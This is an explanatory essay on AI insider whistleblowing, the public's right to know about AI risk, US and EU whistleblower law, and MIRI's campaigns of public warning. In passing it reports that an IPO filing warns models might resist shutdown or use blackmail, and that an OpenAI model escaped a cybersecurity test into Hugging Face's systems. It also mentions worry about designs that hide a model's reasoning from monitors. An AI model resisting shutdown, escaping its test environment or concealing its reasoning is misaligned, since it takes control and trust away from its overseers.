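1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and never punish such criticism by withholding equity that people have already earned.
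2. Give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organization.
3. Support open criticism, and let staff take their concerns to the public too, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The boldest request was about confidential information, and the signatories limited it. They accepted that staff should release no more than necessary and, once a good anonymous process existed, should try it first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to go to the public. A company could therefore make public disclosure of its secrets much less likely by setting up a process that employees trusted.

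### The argument for a right to know

A right to warn belongs to the speaker, and means that her employer may not gag or punish her. A right to know belongs to the listener and demands more, because somebody then has a duty to tell. The signatories did not use the phrase "right to know", and they did not mention consent. They argued that without effective government oversight, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But their text contains most of an argument for the public's right to know, which in full goes roughly like this:

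1. Advanced AI exposes everyone to a serious risk.
2. The people who bear this risk did not consent to it.
3. Insiders hold information about the risk that outsiders lack.
4. No regulator reliably receives that information.
5. People who bear a serious risk without having consented to it are entitled to what others know about it.
6. So insiders should tell them, or at the very least nobody should stop insiders from telling them.

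Insiders know things outsiders don't. Karl Koch, who founded the Berlin nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) and co-wrote the article with Sayidali and Ganz, gave an example in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said he knew of a frontier lab whose monitoring broke after a major release and stayed broken for, he thought, three to four weeks, and users of the model had no way to find out.

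Consent is more debatable. Using a chatbot does not mean agreeing that its maker should try to build a superintelligence, and people who have never used one bear the same risk. But nobody asks each citizen individually about power stations or air traffic either. To the extent that people consent to shared risks, they do so by electing governments that set the rules. An AI company could reasonably say that it operates lawfully under such a government and needs no further permission. But voters can only give permission this way if they have some idea of what they are permitting, so they still have a claim to the information.

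The signatories' claim that companies had only weak obligations to share information with governments, and none to share it with civil society, was truer in 2024 than it is now. California has begun requiring frontier labs to report serious safety incidents, and some labs have given outsiders access. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report from October 2026, describes Anthropic's deal to give staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, "employee-like access" to its systems. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share. As such arrangements improve, the case grows stronger for an insider to tell a regulator or an auditor first, and the public only if that fails.

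### Patients, neighbors and citizens

The moral premise that people who bear a risk are entitled to hear about it already has the force of law in several fields, of which medicine is the most familiar. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a young man that an operation on his back carried about a 1% risk of paralysis. An American appeals court held that doctors must disclose the risks that a reasonable patient would think important in deciding whether to go ahead. It rejected the older rule that doctors need only disclose what other doctors usually do.

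That ruling is relevant to AI in two ways. Experts did not get to decide which risks were worth mentioning, and a 1% chance was large enough to mention because the harm was so grave. The comparison fails once the patient has heard the risk, because he can refuse the operation, while a person who hears about the danger of superintelligence can't decline to take part. The surgeon's 1% also came from experience with many similar operations, and there are no past superintelligences to base an estimate on.

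People who live near a chemical plant are a closer comparison, since they never agreed to the risk and can't easily leave. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the next year the company had a smaller leak in West Virginia. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986. It requires companies to tell local emergency planners and fire departments which hazardous chemicals they store, report accidental releases, and submit yearly figures on their toxic emissions, which the government publishes.

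Companies must report these emissions even when they are legal. This addresses the problem the signatories described in AI, where ordinary whistleblower protections covered illegal conduct but the risks they feared were not yet regulated. Because the law makes the company responsible for reporting, residents also don't have to depend on an employee brave enough to speak out. Reported emissions of the chemicals originally listed fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, though researchers disagree about how much of this the publicity caused. But a factory can measure the benzene it releases, and toxicologists broadly agree on what benzene does to people, whereas AI risk has no comparable unit and experts disagree about whether the worst harm is possible at all.

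The Aarhus Convention of 1998, a United Nations treaty whose members are mostly European, gives people the right to environmental information held by public authorities, without having to say why they want it. It also gives them rights to take part in environmental decisions and to go to court. It is a better model for AI risk than medical consent, because it gives people information they need to make decisions together. Someone worried about extinction cannot move away from the danger, but she can vote, join a campaign or write to her representative. When a threat is imminent, the treaty also requires authorities to immediately release any information that could help people prevent or limit the harm.

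Its weakness as a model is that it mainly binds governments, which can hand over only the information they hold. A citizen's request will produce nothing if the lab hasn't given the government any information. An AI version would also need something like the 1986 law to make companies disclose the information first.

### What Anthropic had to tell investors

American law does require companies to disclose serious risks to potential investors. In October 2026, Anthropic filed the documents for its initial public offering. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned in the 335-page filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also wrote that models might "resist shutdown" and resort to blackmail to keep themselves running. By comparison, SpaceX devoted 38 pages of a filing of more than 250 to its risks,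 according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

A company selling shares must disclose what a reasonable investor would think important, and buyers can sue if it leaves such things out. This is close to the test the judges applied to surgeons, except that the duty comes from the sale. Someone who buys $500 worth of Anthropic shares is legally entitled to an honest account of the risks, while someone who buys none can only read what the company discloses to investors, even though a catastrophe could kill either of them.

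Anyone can read it, so it also warns the public, but Anthropic wrote it for investors. As Mint reports, the company said that if its models outran its safety measures, the results could include "regulatory intervention, or reputational harm", and could hurt the business. New regulation is a risk to shareholders, but it may protect everyone else. A list of things that might lower the share price won't necessarily tell citizens what they would want to know, such as how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, which tests its models have failed and what it would do if a model resisted shutdown.

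The filing is only modest evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whom CBS News consulted, said companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks, and their lawyers have reason to include too much. Still, The State of AI, a commentary site, argued in September, before the filing, that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it was part of the brand, and that a warning made under legal liability was different. Signing the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement in 2023 had carried no such liability.

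### Objections to telling the public

One objection is that people can do nothing about the danger, so telling them will only frighten them. Courts have dealt with a version of this objection. The judges in the surgery case let doctors withhold a risk when hearing it would itself seriously harm the patient, but not merely because the patient might then refuse a treatment the doctor thought he needed. By the same reasoning, an AI company could not justify silence by saying that the public might demand a slowdown.

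People can also do something about the risk. One person can't avoid it, but many people acting together can change the law, as they did after Bhopal. Even news of something nobody can change is useful to some people. A man with an incurable illness may retire early or make peace with his brother, and most people would be angry to learn that his doctor had decided he was better off not knowing.

However, unlike patients, people watching the evening news cannot ask not to be told. The right to know does not remove this drawback of public warnings, but it is a reason to put information where people who want it can find it, and to explain the uncertainty along with the danger.

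A second objection is that confidentiality has legitimate uses. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) support stronger protection but warn that too broad a law could let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to competitors. Publishing a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards could also help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets.

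The 1986 chemicals law lets a company keep the exact identity of a chemical secret if it can justify this to the government, but the company must still reveal it to a doctor who needs it to treat someone. Many warnings about AI would not need such a compromise. For example, an employee can report that the monitoring was off for three weeks without telling a competitor anything useful.

Sometimes, though, the hazard is itself a trade secret. In 2026, some researchers at OpenAI worried about new model designs that would reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. People can now read those written steps for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, so such a design would make models harder to check. It would also be one of the most valuable secrets in the industry. A researcher can't properly explain the worry to outsiders without describing the design, so it seems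 right for an auditor who has promised confidentiality to hear it before the public does.

Finally, a skeptic can object that the right to know covers known hazards, and that an estimate of the chance of extinction is just an opinion. This is the most damaging objection to the argument as people usually make it, because it undercuts the claim that insiders know more. Insiders do know more than outsiders about failed tests, broken monitoring and what the company does when a safety concern threatens a deadline, but they may know little more than a well-read outsider about whether a system that does not exist yet would kill everyone. On this view, insiders have a duty to tell the public the facts they know, but only the same right as anyone else to voice their forecasts.

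Insiders' beliefs are themselves facts that outsiders would have trouble finding out. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a post that Mikita Balesni wrote while he worked at OpenAI, saying he thought AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans". This does not show that the risk is above 10%. But if a mechanic would not fly in the planes he services, passengers would want to know that, even if other mechanics think he is wrong. They would also want to know how many mechanics hold each view.

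### What keeps insiders quiet

OpenAI's retreat removed one threat to people's money, but Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise did not change the law. Any frontier lab could still propose a similar contract. A court would probably refuse to enforce it against a genuine whistleblower, but few people want to risk being sued by a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Current employees also have to worry about their jobs and about which conversations need permission. In the fall of 2026, OpenAI's security team called in Balesni and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. It found that some of them had used disappearing messages with him on the app Signal, and a week later it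 fired all three.

OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why it fired them. OpenAI told the *Journal* that the three had broken "clear policies for handling sensitive information" and that it had not fired them for raising concerns. The researchers denied sharing confidential information outside the company and said they never got a written explanation. Balesni said OpenAI had authorized him to discuss a safety proposal with Greenblatt, who denies leaking anything to reporters. Korbak said the company told him he had breached its trust by dealing with a third party "through unsanctioned channels".

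Neither outsiders nor most of OpenAI's staff can tell who is right, and that uncertainty is enough to make the staff cautious. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He isn't neutral, but it would be odd if his colleagues weren't afraid. Not long before, he had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so. In a letter to OpenAI's board, the three asked the company to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, so that nobody has to guess. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company strongly agreed with their recommendations. thezvi argues that such statements can't restore trust, since OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them, and that the company will have to show over time that critics keep their jobs.

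Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for firing her, which she denies.

Koch said that most insiders who raise concerns have a good relationship with their organization, so calling a whistleblower lawyer feels extreme to them. He recalled figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, suggesting that more than 70% of the people who brought it information had first raised the matter inside their company. AIWI looked at six publicly identified AI whistleblowers and found that all six had also raised their concerns internally first.

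Koch's organization has surveyed frontier lab employees about all this. In the podcast interview he reported these preliminary results:

- Roughly half had little confidence in their own ability to judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.
- None was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.
- More than 90% could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers.
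- 55% worked at companies that say they have a whistleblowing policy but did not know that it existed.

One respondent worried about turning minor issues into major crises. Another expected official reporting to lead to subtle penalties rather than dismissal. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who had not asked about the company's procedures because "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly".

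Koch gave no sample size for the survey. His team circulated it partly through its own network, so the respondents were probably more interested in whistleblowing than the average employee. That may have inflated the reported fear of retaliation. It also makes the respondents' ignorance more striking, because people in touch with a whistleblower organization should be better than most at naming one. AIWI has since designed a more careful survey with Coventry University. AIWI is inviting staff from six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and has added trivial questions that only real employees should be able to answer.

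Uncertainty about what counts as a serious risk may be the easiest of these barriers to lower. Since late 2024, AIWI has run Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask an independent expert a question without revealing confidential information or naming their company. Someone worried by a test result can find out whether experts would also worry before deciding whether to risk their career over it.

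The labs have made some changes too. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns after the row over exit agreements. Anthropic later said it would publish its own, which Koch welcomed because no scandal had forced it to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) reports that four companies said they protected people who reported in good faith without being certain of a violation. But Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint.

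More insiders now speak anonymously. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. That is more than the named cases the organization had documented in almost a decade. An anonymous source can inform the public, but readers find it harder to judge whether the source was in a position to know.

### What the law protects

In 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and lost her job for warning a government agency, because she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. The table shows the main protections as they stood in December 2026.

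| Law | Status | What a worker may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | In force | Violations of law | Government agencies, or inside the company |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Dangers from a "catastrophic" risk, and violations of SB 53 itself | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or inside the company |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | "Substantial and specific" dangers, security weaknesses and violations of law | The government, or inside the company |
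| EU whistleblower directive | Has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public |

LawAI, a legal research institute, reminded California's policymakers of section 1102.5 when they were considering new rules, because a report prepared for them had left it out. SB 53 goes further by covering some dangers even when no law has been broken. However, it counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and it mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer on another team who finds the same problem may have to rely on section 1102.5.

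The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would set a lower bar. It would also make contracts that waive its protections unenforceable, which would deal with exit agreements like OpenAI's, at least for reports to the government. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill.

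The bill offers whistleblowers no reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined cases in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 and concluded that programs would work better if they paid people, protected them and let them report anonymously. By mid-2025, the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers. Rewards would be some help to an AI researcher with millions in equity, but the SEC funds its awards from penalties on companies, and a company that has broken no law pays no penalty.

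Another proposal in Congress could displace some existing protections. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a package that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the package would move the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The original draft had its own whistleblower protections, though Sayidali and colleagues consider Grassley's stronger.

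Bullock and Arnold note that Grassley's bill would probably not protect someone who reports "fears of highly speculative future harms", a limit that matters a great deal to people worried about extinction. A researcher who tells the government that her company misrepresented the results of a safety test would have a good claim to protection, but one who warns that the model after next might kill everyone probably would not, although that outcome is far worse.

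The bill would not protect disclosures to journalists or campaign groups either, nor does SB 53. European law is closer to what the signatories asked for. The directive protects people who go public if the authorities have failed to act in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But they must be reporting a breach of law, and an employee in San Francisco probably could not rely on the directive. Someone who leaves an American lab and warns the public, as Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, still depends mostly on what their contract allows and whether the company decides to sue.

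## A research institute turns to public warning

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, don't depend on a frontier lab for their salaries, so they could have warned the public at any time, but for most of the institute's history they concentrated on other work. In 2023 they turned to public warning and chose to speak very bluntly, which started a continuing argument with others who worry about AI risk.

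### Giving up on a solution in time

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky looked into how to make such an AI safe, he decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, now called the alignment problem. Malo Bourgon, then the new chief executive, tells this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. The staff spent several years building a community of people interested in existential risk, then worked on the mathematical theory of reasoning agents, and in 2017 began a new program that involved more engineering. Nate Soares, now the institute's president, wrote in December 2020 that this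 program had "largely failed".

They spent the next two years looking for a better plan. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

Two things in 2023 changed the minds of MIRI's staff about what to do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected, which suggested that research had less time to succeed. In a poll that fall, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was nine years until AGI. The public and politicians also took the danger more seriously than the staff had expected. Yudkowsky's March essay in *TIME*, in which he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

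Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but he chose it because every other plan he knew of looked worse. He also called Hinton's and Bengio's public statements "pivotal" to the change in mood, and mentioned the one-sentence statement on extinction. MIRI's staff already believed AI was dangerous, but other people's openness helped convince them that speaking publicly was a good use of their money.

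Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, added a dissent to his announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that technical arguments, ideally grounded in experiments, would influence regulators and lab managers more than philosophical arguments would influence the public. A commenter thought alignment might be solvable within ten years, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to it. The commenter noted that physicists spent decades looking for the ether until Einstein showed that they had been using the wrong concepts. The commenter also worried that "generalized hopelessness" would discourage people from trying. This is a drawback of MIRI's kind of warning, because the people most likely to hear that alignment is hopeless are the ones who might have worked on it.

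### The 2024 strategy

In May 2024 MIRI published a communications strategy by Gretta Duleba, who managed its communications. The objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. "We do not want to shift the Overton window, we want to shatter it", she wrote. MIRI asked governments that were not yet ready for a shutdown to build an "off switch", the legal and technical capacity to carry one out if they later decided to.

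Duleba's main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with national security experience. She also wanted to reach the general public because elected politicians like to please their constituents. She did not expect to convince a large majority of recognized AI experts and did not think it necessary, contrary to the common view in the 2010s that one had to convince them first. She still wanted MIRI to debate very technical people, as a way of "putting ourselves on trial".

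Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, and she explained why MIRI would not be. Plenty of other groups were already building coalitions and making compromises, and many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but softened their message in public. She thought audiences were numb to ordinary politics and could tell when someone was manipulating them. Most importantly, she thought nobody would do something as drastic as MIRI was asking without hearing the whole reason. These arguments partly conflict. If MIRI is only adding the bluntness that other groups lack, those groups are doing useful work, but if only the full message can succeed, they are largely wasting their time.

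Duleba also listed things MIRI would not invest in, including protests, demonstrations of alarming AI abilities, and Yudkowsky's fame. (She hoped to find another spokesperson.) She asked readers who had kept quiet about the danger to raise it with their friends and family, find out where those people got stuck, and report back.

MIRI found it hard to be blunt and careful at once. Mitchell Howe, who left a nineteen-year teaching career to write for the institute, described its rules in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*. Writers should sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants "(and no more)", avoid weak arguments even when they would persuade, and label guesses as guesses. They should never ask for a small measure as a step toward the one they want. As a result, the team published less than some members had hoped, Howe admits in *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*.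 The senior staff knew the many ways clever readers misunderstand MIRI's arguments, the new writers knew how to explain hard ideas to ordinary people, and each group doubted that the other's approach would work. They settled some of these disagreements by talking and began testing messages to settle the rest. For 2025 they planned to publish sooner and accept some awkwardness.

### Soares's argument for courage

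In June 2025, three months before he and Yudkowsky published a book on the danger of AI, Soares told others who were worried about it that they were being cowardly. He later admitted that he had mixed two complaints together.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares wrote that people are very good at picking up social cues, so they copy a speaker's attitude to what she is saying. If she seems ashamed of thinking that AI might kill everyone, they treat it as a shameful thing to think, and if she treats it as an obvious and serious threat, they are more likely to do the same. A worried person who brings up the subject with an apologetic laugh will therefore get a poor reception, and may conclude that people aren't ready to hear about it. Soares suspected that many people confuse "I would be uncomfortable saying this" with "this would go over badly". Someone who makes that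 mistake never finds out she is wrong, because she either says nothing or says it in a way that produces the reaction she feared.

He also complained that people who feared superintelligence talked to officials about terrorists making bioweapons instead, because it sounded more respectable. By courage he meant plainly naming what one thinks the real problem is, which a person can do politely and without pretending to be certain. He considered it courageous to say "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death," but not to remark that everyone would be against AI helping terrorists with bioweapons when one's main fear is something else. By his standard, even a lab employee could be courageous by saying that nobody should be allowed to race toward superintelligence, and that they were doing it only because they expected to do it better than the next person.

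The table lists his main evidence that plain speaking works.

| What Soares reports | Kind of evidence | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| At a dinner in late 2024, the boldest thing other guests would say was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he feared superintelligence "wiping us completely off the map". | Anecdote | Soares chose which dinners to describe and could not share all the details |
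| He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals about the book. Five praised it strongly, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. | Endorsements, with a count | Only seven people |
| Almost all the well-known people they reached through loose personal connections thought the issue important, and most endorsed the book. | Endorsements, without a count | They gave up keeping a record of whom they had asked |
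| A friend who had helped draft a California AI bill and favored caution said the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. | One skeptic's partial change of mind | The friend was still not sure that a blunter bill would have done better |

Soares also reported the failures. Few of the famous strangers they emailed replied, and most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. His openness makes the rest of his account easier to believe, but praise for a book is a weak sign of agreement with it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI center, wrote in his endorsement that he was "skeptical that the current trajectory of AI development will lead to human extinction" but that the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

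The evidence mostly supports his claim about content, since it shows that a number of eminent people outside the AI industry can read that AI is likely to kill everyone without dismissing the authors as cranks. It shows almost nothing about whether listeners copy a speaker's shame, because the dinner guests and the official differed in what they said as well as how they said it. Testing that would require the same speaker to deliver the same words confidently to one audience and apologetically to another.

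In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares gives reasons against leading with milder issues that don't depend on how listeners feel. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism would do little to prevent superintelligence, and there may be no time to introduce people to the danger gradually. He also thinks that people who argue from concerns they consider secondary tend to argue badly, and that listeners notice. Leahy and Gabe, of the AI safety company Conjecture, had earlier made a moral argument. They wrote that hiding one's beliefs in ways that predictably mislead people is lying, whatever the intention, and that people who do so make it harder for others to speak. They added that readers who felt stuck in the Overton window were themselves creating it.

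### What other worried people replied

Most of the people who replied to Soares on the forum LessWrong shared his fear of AI to some degree. One agreed that speakers should not act ashamed, but noted that this advice applies to any position. Someone who thinks there is a real existential risk and that society should do more about it can say so confidently without adopting MIRI's view that everyone will die. This seems right, so Soares's advice about how to speak is no reason to prefer his message to a milder one.

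Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought it was usually a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it so. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, and may not feel free to ask for reasons. He preferred to state his concerns plainly while showing which parts he expected people to doubt. For example, he thought it was easier to persuade someone that AI is a huge deal than that an AI might want to take our stuff. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what the listener already believes. He said he had mainly been thinking of people who get caught up in arguing over whether the chance of disaster is 25% or 90%, and then give an elected official a vague answer, although they all think the race is reckless.

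Another commenter knew people who had worked on that California bill, SB 1047, and said they were already happy to call it ridiculous that AI companies faced so few constraints on extreme risks. Soares objected that the word "risks" describes unlikely events, and that one doesn't suggest a conversation about "gravity risks" when a car is hurtling toward a cliff. He also pointed out that someone who speaks frankly when asked may still write a timid bill. The two may have known different people, and neither could show whose acquaintances were more typical.

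SB 1047 was the main test case in Soares's disagreement with a friend who helped draft it. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports, in Soares's rough summary. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatened extinction and to design the bill to address that threat. His friend thought the veto showed that the bill should have been milder. Soares thought it should have been blunter, because politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance had talked about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry. He asked who would respond to the end of the world by requesting annual reports. He accepted that his friend could draw the opposite conclusion from the same events.

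Soares's critic asked who would have switched from opposing SB 1047 to supporting it if it had been stronger, since AI companies and investors had led the lobbying against it. Soares recalled telling the drafters that his version would be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation, though he said this memory might be hindsight. The critic thought the bill would have reduced the danger somewhat, though not nearly enough. Later events support the critic's view a little. Scott Wiener, the senator behind SB 1047, introduced the milder SB 53, which became law in 2025 and protects some AI employees who report catastrophic dangers. But SB 53 does not stop anyone from building a superintelligence, so it would not count as a success by MIRI's standard.

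One commenter, who put the chance of disaster closer to 25%, refused to say "this is ridiculous and should stop" because he thought a coalition to stop AI might leave the world worse off in many of the cases where things would otherwise have gone well. He compared saying it to leftists in Iran saying the Shah's regime should end, which was true in a way but left out what might replace it. Someone replied that many worried people would stop AI if they could do it well, but end up telling outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter admitted he had made that mistake and said he was trying to say more often that he wished people just wouldn't build AI.

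In late 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander raised a related objection to people who call on companies, their employees and whole countries to stop even if nobody else does. thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* summarizes his reasoning. Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, survival will depend partly on having companies that take alignment seriously, so calls for careful companies to drop out would have done harm. thezvi replies that someone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. MIRI officially demands an international halt, which Alexander also wants, so they disagree less than the arguments suggest.

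### The cost of being wrong

MIRI's message is unusually easy to discredit because it is so definite. A commenter on Bourgon's announcement worried that MIRI might put all its effort into saying that alignment is hard, and that researchers might then make progress on it, or appear to. Most people can't tell real progress from apparent progress, so MIRI and its allies might lose too much credibility to warn about anything else. Others answered that MIRI should say what it thinks, and that people ought to trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. This is a good principle for an honest forecaster, but it does not help if the progress is not real and people stop listening to a warning they should heed.

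People also judge forecasters on their past forecasts, and Yudkowsky's are mixed. A critic in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* recalled that Yudkowsky had expected a small group to write an AI that would then improve itself, had mocked the neural networks that led to today's systems, and had played down the importance of computing power. But Yudkowsky was right much earlier than most people that AI would become powerful and that its makers would struggle to control it. Listeners still have to decide how much to trust him about what happens next.

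Seth Herd, who worries about AI himself, suggested that MIRI could avoid the problem by reporting the range of expert opinion. He argued that if some experts think disaster is 99% likely and others think it 1% likely, nobody knows, and that alone should be enough to alarm people. A MIRI employee, speaking for himself, replied that MIRI had never claimed to represent anybody else, and that the Center for AI Safety's statement already showed agreement. Both approaches are honest. Herd's is safer for a speaker who wants to keep the public's trust for years, but people learn from MIRI's what an average would not show them, that some who have studied AI risk for two decades think disaster is close to certain.

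### The book and what it achieved

In September 2025, Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title they meant literally. They argued that developers grow AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, so nobody understands them well enough to control a superintelligence made this way. They concluded that if one were built, people everywhere would die, no matter who built it.

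According to MIRI (2025), the book reached number seven on *The New York Times*' nonfiction list and drew endorsements from Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the economist Ben Bernanke, among others. Some journalists called it a must-read, and others dismissed it. Interviews with the authors drew millions of views. The book still cost MIRI far more to produce and promote than it earned, as the authors had expected.

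The bestseller ranking partly measures how well organized MIRI's supporters are, so it is weaker evidence of public interest than it looks. In June, Soares had asked readers of his essay to order the book in advance because a place on the lists would bring attention, and MIRI (2026) later told its supporters that the book might never have made the *Times* list without their help. Some buyers were therefore already convinced and were in effect paying to get the book in front of others, which is a legitimate tactic.

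MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's influence but saw good signs. Its staff found that strangers knew more about the subject, that journalists now routinely mentioned the possibility of rogue superintelligence, and that some members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking. MIRI reported this in a fundraising appeal, however, and AI models were improving quickly, which would have drawn more attention to the subject even without the book. It asked for $6 million and raised just over $1.8 million, plus a matching grant. For 2026 it planned to spend about $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then included most of its policy work.

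MIRI also began to help other people speak. In March 2026 it urged supporters to buy tickets for *The AI Doc*, a documentary it had not made. In July it helped to pay for a month-long bootcamp in Berkeley. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* reports that nearly 60 online video makers lived there rent-free, on condition that they posted a short video every day. The videos could be about anything, as long as they were not "neglectfully misinformed" or needlessly cruel. That rule was much looser than the ones Howe had written about less than two years earlier, which suggests that MIRI was now willing to give up some control over the message to reach a larger audience.

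### "Do not accept"

In November 2026 MIRI launched an advertising campaign with the agency Don't Panic. *rcc's Shortform* (2026) relays a report that they planned to show a film in cinemas and put up outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon complained that the public "never agreed to the risks" of the AI companies' race.

MIRI made consent the theme of its whole campaign, though the insiders who signed the "Right to Warn" letter had not mentioned it. The campaign's website, *Do not accept*, presents a mock version of the terms and conditions that people click through without reading. According to these terms, visitors have accepted that AIs are already escaping their makers' control, that the makers don't understand how they work, that companies break their safety commitments, that "this will very likely kill everyone", and that nobody can stop because someone else might build it first.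 Each term is followed by the line "You don't have to accept this", and at the end visitors can add their names to a count of people who do not accept.

The evidence on the site is uneven. It supports the claim about escaping control with a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, in which some 700 AI agents joined an attack during an OpenAI test. It supports the claim about broken commitments with Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safety measures fell behind, which Anthropic dropped in 2026. But the evidence that extinction is "very likely" begins with the Center for AI Safety's statement, whose signatories agreed only that the risk of extinction deserved priority. MIRI's staff think extinction is very likely, but most of the signatories never said so.

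On LessWrong, rcc was glad that MIRI was advertising but thought the film would not persuade newcomers. Nobody in it defines superintelligence, which viewers might confuse with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. The film also gives no reason why superintelligence would kill anyone, so its emotional appeal only confirms viewers' existing belief that extinction would be bad. Caleb Biddulph answered that many people already distrust AI companies, know the idea from *The Terminator*, and respond better if the feeling comes before the argument. Herd thought almost any advertisement was better than none, because society advertises the things it cares about and an absence of ads suggests that few people care. This applies even if the film persuades nobody, since a worried viewer in a full cinema learns that everyone else there has seen it too.

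The Future of Life Institute had chosen gentler themes for its own campaign that February. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) reports that the institute spent $8 million to build support for regulation and government oversight. By early December, MIRI's campaign had run for less than a month, not long enough to show whether its blunter approach works better.

### Did the warnings help to create the labs?

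Critics also charge that early warnings from Yudkowsky and MIRI helped create the companies they now want to shut down, which is a more serious accusation than bad advertising. This is the best-known example in AI of an attention hazard.

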